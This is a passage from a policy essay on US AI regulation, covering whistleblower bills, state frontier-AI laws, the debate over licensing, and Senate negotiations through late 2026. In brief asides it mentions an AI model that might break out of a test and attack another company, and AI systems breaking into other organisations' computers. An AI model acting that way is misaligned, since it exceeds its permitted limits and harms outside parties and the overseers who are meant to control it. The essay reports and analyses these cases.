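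The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it applies only to government employees. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, protections for private-sector workers are generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws also require a legal violation, though New York's does not.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

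Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa who by then chaired the full Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to fill this gap on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects current and former employees and contractors of any company, whatever its size, when they report either of two things:

- an "AI violation", which means a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
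- an "AI security vulnerability", which means a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The worker need only reasonably believe that the problem exists. The second category would clearly cover the flaws that Saunders described at OpenAI.

A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court, with a right to a jury trial. A successful worker would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first.

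Proving retaliation is usually the hardest part of a whistleblower case. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the two were unrelated. The bill uses the burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This would make a case like the executive's much easier to bring, though it would not by itself decide the case in the employee's favour.

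The bill has limits that its supporters mention less often. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can act on them, but not statements to journalists or the public. A company could therefore still ask departing staff not to criticise it publicly, as OpenAI did, if it left them free to go to the government. Saunders and Mitchell had also asked for a clear place to take concerns, staffed by people who understood the technology, but the bill refers to "the appropriate regulatory official" without creating one.

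The sponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act do not credit the hearing. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cites a letter about OpenAI's agreements that Grassley sent to Altman in August 2024, the month before the hearing. The 22 groups that wrote in support of the bill pointed to a public statement by AI company employees in June 2024, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Saunders had signed that statement, so he was repeating to the subcommittee a demand that he and his colleagues had already made, and Grassley could have taken it directly from them.

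The bill is linked to the hearing by similar content and some of the same people. Hawley, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee all questioned the witnesses and later co-sponsored the bill. Blumenthal was not an original sponsor. The testimony may have helped win over those three senators, but none of the sponsors' statements in Grassley's release mentions it.

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no further action more than a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate's version of that bill failed to reach the floor on a vote of 50 to 46, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported in September, so the amendment did not get a floor vote either. Negotiators for the two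 chambers could still add it to the final text. The defence bill was still pending in mid-November, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass it without provisions that would hurt the AI chip industry.

The whistleblower bill also has a House version, from Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The draft Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower protections, though it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

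### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could kill everyone. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post drew 159 million views. Hours before the post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether "things are moving too fast" and said he was not sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

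Coxon's case was quite different from Saunders's. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the race would eventually force companies to "skip steps in the oversight process".

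The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have done little for him. He spoke to the public, and the bill does not cover public disclosures. He also did not report that Anthropic had failed to respond to a specific danger. The bill is designed for someone who finds a particular problem and reports it to the authorities. It would have been more useful to an OpenAI employee who knew in advance that a model might break out of a test and attack another company, and who had seen managers ignore the risk.

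Coxon's resignation drew more attention to AI regulation in general than to this bill. A week later, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but did not expect quick results. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act. They demanded binding safety standards and independent audits as a minimum, but mentioned whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserved attention, although Kokotajlo was one of the signatories. The bill's best chance of a vote, the defence amendment, predated Coxon's post by about three months.

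### What the states required

State legislators were working on AI safety at the same time as Congress. None of the three main state bills on frontier AI would have required a licence.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, filings with a new state office |
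| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Yes, as judged by the developer | No | No |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblower terms | Employees and some contractors, even if no law was broken | Employees who manage the most serious risks | None of its own |
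| Licence | No | No | No |

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, was the strictest bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing official approval before release, but the state could have sued if their judgement proved wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill twelve days after the insiders' hearing, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

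Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. It dropped the vetoed bill's duty to hold back dangerous models and instead required developers to publish and report information. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. A company could comply by following a weak framework, the same problem Toner had described with promises that companies write for themselves.

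The law's whistleblower protections are also narrower than SB 1047's. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments limited who qualifies and weakened other safeguards. The special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who trained new models, would probably not be covered. The danger must also meet the same high threshold for catastrophe that the FRONTIER Act later adopted. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's standard better suited to risks that are still uncertain.

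Still, SB 53 partly closes the gap in another way. It makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework, so other employees have a legal violation to report, and California's general whistleblower law protects such reports. Toner had told the senators that insiders needed special protection partly because so few other rules applied to AI companies, and California later added some.

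New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. The amended law adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the office cannot refuse a company permission to release a model. The act has no whistleblower section, which matters less in New York than it would elsewhere because the state's general law already protects workers who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

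### Did the hearings shape these laws?

The best evidence that the hearings influenced state legislation is the people involved. In August 2024 Bengio and Russell signed a joint letter supporting California's SB 1047. They called the bill light-touch and noted that it had no licensing regime, so it was much less than they had asked the Senate for a year earlier. Saunders and Kokotajlo also wrote in support, criticising OpenAI for opposing the bill after Altman had repeatedly called for regulation. OpenAI said that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI, which was at least consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency.

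SB 1047's shutdown requirement also resembles the kill switch that Russell proposed in July 2023. But Russell had written about switching off AI systems for years before he testified, and advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill. Wiener published a first outline on September 13, 2023, the day after the subcommittee's third hearing. He must have started work before that hearing, so it can't have prompted the outline, though the two earlier hearings might have contributed.

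The September 2024 hearing came too late to influence SB 1047, which had already passed the legislature. The bill would have protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law, so California's legislators had already approved a version of what Saunders asked Congress for. Wiener included whistleblower protection in the first version of SB 53 in early 2025, and his own vetoed SB 1047 is a more likely source for it than the Senate testimony. He added the transparency rules that summer, which he said drew on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after the veto.

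The sponsors themselves cited federal inaction. When OpenAI argued that the matter belonged to Congress, Wiener replied that he would have preferred a federal law too, but that Congress had not passed one and he doubted it would. Hochul said that New York was building on California's framework while the federal government "lags behind". They had reason to complain, because as late as August 2026 a tracker of selected federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

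Federal inaction does more to explain why the states legislated than what they wrote. The documented sources for the content of their laws are Newsom's experts, the advocacy groups and, in New York's case, California's law. The hearings probably helped make the witnesses and their arguments better known, but the states would have had access to both without the hearings.

Harris's testimony helps explain why none of the state laws includes licensing. He told Blumenthal that California "would not be able to achieve" licensing and registration, because its agencies were much smaller than federal ones, it had a budget deficit, and the AI industry was politically powerful there. He had also watched lobbyists persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute. SB 1047 had changed in a similar way. Early versions would have created a new state division to oversee frontier models,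 but Wiener removed that provision in August 2024 after industry objected.

By 2026 the states were trying to influence Congress. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed the September letter to the Senate asking Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

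## Why Congress has not passed a licensing law

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on licensing AI developers. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned the licensing proposal in their 2023 framework into a bill, so no roll call shows who opposed it or why. Any explanation has to be based on what happened to milder proposals and what members said about them.

### The route through the Senate

Blumenthal's subcommittee could question witnesses about any aspect of AI, but it did not control the bills that followed. The Risk Evaluation Act has stalled in the Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills. Ted Cruz, its chairman since January 2025, decides which bills the committee will amend and vote on. He had already blocked a Section 230 bill from the same two sponsors.

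Cruz can't be the reason no licensing law passed in the first two years, because Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the committee then. The committee approved an AI accountability bill from John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, and Amy Klobuchar, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Even that bill, which would have required much less of companies than a licence, never became law.

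Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats in 2023 and 2024, so a licensing bill would have needed at least nine Republican votes there and a majority in the Republican-controlled House. Hawley was the framework's only Republican sponsor.

Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, largely decided what reached the Senate floor, and he had his own plan for AI. He and three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, ran nine closed "insight forums" between September and December 2023. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg came to the first, the day after Microsoft's Brad Smith had endorsed licensing at the subcommittee's third hearing. Hawley refused to attend, complaining that the Senate was taking private advice from monopolists. In its roadmap, published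 in May 2024, the group called for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development, but it did not propose licensing and left any rules to the committees. The forums probably reduced support for the framework, since senators had little reason to commit while their leader was still holding meetings.

Congress can pass an AI bill when its members agree. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the Senate without objection and the House by 409 votes to 2. Senate procedure gives opponents many chances to stop a bill, but it doesn't explain why a bill has opponents or why Blumenthal and Hawley never wrote the licensing bill.

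### The case against licences

Some opponents rejected the idea of licensing itself. In *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (R Street Institute, 2025), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank, argues that developers should not be "guilty until proven innocent" of harms that remain hypothetical. Governments treat drug makers roughly this way, so the disagreement is about whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to deserve the same treatment. Thierer prefers best practices, transparency and targeted liability. Liability works best when a company can correct a fault after the first injury, which it can't do with a model it has released for anyone to download.

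Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical objection in June 2023. The cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so a rule that covers a handful of companies at first must either expand to many more developers or exempt models as capable as those it once controlled. They also thought licensing would make AI riskier by concentrating it in a few firms, because a flaw in one company's model would then affect every product built on it.

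Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, doubted that the government could make AI licensing work. Their paper *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. To refuse a licence fairly, a regulator needs a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones, and researchers had not agreed on one. It also needs staff who can run the test, and most qualified people work for the AI companies. Without both, an agency would tend to approve everything or refuse applicants arbitrarily. The 2023 framework was open to this criticism because it listed the programs an applicant must have but not the results those programs must achieve.

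The fullest reply came from Markus Anderljung and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. Some of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier AI differs from ordinary software in three ways:

- dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release;
- developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have it;
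- copies can spread quickly, through publication or theft.

If all three hold, punishing a company afterwards comes too late, so the government has to act before release. The paper proposed safety standards first, then registration and reporting, then a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing. It acknowledged the risks of regulatory capture and slower innovation, and proposed covering only the few models that might threaten public safety.

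This narrow scope is a good answer to the worry about small firms, most of which could never afford to train such a model. It's a weaker answer on open models. A licensing body would sometimes forbid a developer to publish a model's weights, which is the harm that people who think openness makes AI safer want to avoid. Supporters of licensing largely concede the objection about the missing test, since they would set the standards before issuing licences.

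It is hard to show that any of this changed votes. Blumenthal heard the warning about capture at the first hearing but still proposed licensing four months later, with conflict-of-interest rules added. The later move from licensing to mandatory testing fits Guha's criticism, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a testing bill was easier to win support for.

### What the companies wanted

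Altman asked the subcommittee for a licensing agency in May 2023, but on May 8, 2025, he told Cruz's committee that requiring advance approval would be "disastrous", as the R Street Institute notes. He also said it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules.

OpenAI's federal disclosures show that its lobbying spending grew from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation and oppose those who didn't.

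Industry opposition alone doesn't explain why Congress has not passed a licensing law. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft publicly asked for licences, and Congress didn't act. The framework had still not been introduced as a bill 20 months after it came out, when Altman called prior approval disastrous. Thierer thinks Altman and other technology executives changed their position partly because Washington had changed first.

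A more cynical reading is that the companies endorsed licensing because they expected nothing to come of it. OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047, a much weaker measure that had a real chance of becoming law, supports this reading. This is still a guess about motives, and OpenAI said it opposed the bill because regulation belonged to Congress.

In September 2026 some executives were again asking for rules. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". The companies did not all want the same law, and asking for regulation in general commits them to little. But if Congress also failed to act when companies asked for rules, their opposition can't have been the only obstacle.

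### Trump, China and the states

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. The new administration also turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which puts more emphasis on promoting the industry. Cruz called the May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race", and its main theme was beating China.

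The argument about China is that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. It is stronger against licensing than against testing or incident reporting, because a licensing agency can hold up a release indefinitely. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia and vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, argued that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

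Congress passed no licensing bill in 2023 or 2024, even though Biden wanted it to legislate on AI and Democrats controlled the Senate. Passing one was already difficult, and Trump's return to office made it harder.

The dispute over preemption explains more of what happened next. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting to keep it. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Senators had refused to cancel state rules without a federal replacement, but they had not agreed on one.

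Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and called for a draft federal law to override the state laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress to override them.

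In principle, this allowed a bargain in which Republicans and the industry accepted a strict rule in return for a single national one. But each side had a reason to hold out. Cruz insisted that federal standards deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, while Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Thierer points out that Congress had already failed to pass a general privacy law partly because of disagreements over preemption and liability. These disagreements therefore predate the debate about AI licences, and a better licensing proposal would not have resolved them.

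### September 2026

A lack of evidence of danger does not fully explain why Congress has not passed a licensing law. By September 2026, AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers and company insiders were warning of catastrophe, but there was still no such law. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune, by then majority leader, said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me".

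Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that came closer to licensing than the Risk Evaluation Act does. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters account of the draft. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike a licensing law, the draft would let a company release a model without prior approval unless the government blocked it. The draft would override state laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

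On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 29 the negotiations had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

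Later the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers of frontier AI would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

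Cruz objected, and one objection was enough to block the bill. He said it gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also warned against legislating hastily, and he had a point, since Warner's bill did not have a number yet. His objection is not evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Meanwhile, Trump was having lunch with the heads of the leading AI companies. The White House then released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by the president and the executives, which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. According to Roll Call, it left open the possibility of writing these commitments into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Nichols, 2026, *GOP's lost week*). When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate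 themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

Senate Republicans were less sure. Thune called the commitment a step in the right direction but still wanted to write some protections into law. John Hoeven of North Dakota said AI, like any other industry, needed rules set in statute. Rick Scott of Florida thought the companies ultimately had to do the right thing themselves. Kennedy, who had told the subcommittee in 2023 that small steps were more likely than a big bill, said he trusted the AI companies "like a rest-stop bathroom". He still did not want a regulator. He proposed a kill switch that the companies would control, and he thought any larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

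The House was another obstacle. Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-regulate", and Trump had called the warnings a "hoax". A Senate agreement would have had to get past both men. Their opposition is probably enough to explain why no strong law passed in the autumn of 2026, whatever the senators did. The failure of 2023 and 2024 had more to do with a proposal that its sponsors never finished and a Senate majority too small to pass it. In both periods, nobody had put together a text that 60 senators and the House would accept.

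### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) gave them up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, based on a provisional count the next day. With 56 seats, they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Cruz would no longer chair the committee that handles most of these bills. Hashim also expected members to be less afraid of the industry's money, because Leading the Future had lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups favouring AI safety had won several.

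Hashim predicted that a bill with mandatory testing "and approval of the most powerful models" would pass in the first few months of 2027. That would be close to licensing. The Democrats who are likely to write the bill have been more cautious. Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee again, published principles in October that call for federal standards, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits. The principles do not include a licence. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that they also leave enforcement for later. Lori Trahan's deputy chief of staff told Reuters that she plans to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed, newly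 elected to the Senate from Michigan, went further during his campaign, calling for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies.

Democrats were still making their case for the next Congress on December 1, when Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party could not wait until the 2028 election to deliver. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and on Hashim's provisional numbers, Democrats would need to win over 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which Trump would find harder to refuse. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, mentioned that route and said the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate", especially if a crisis came first.
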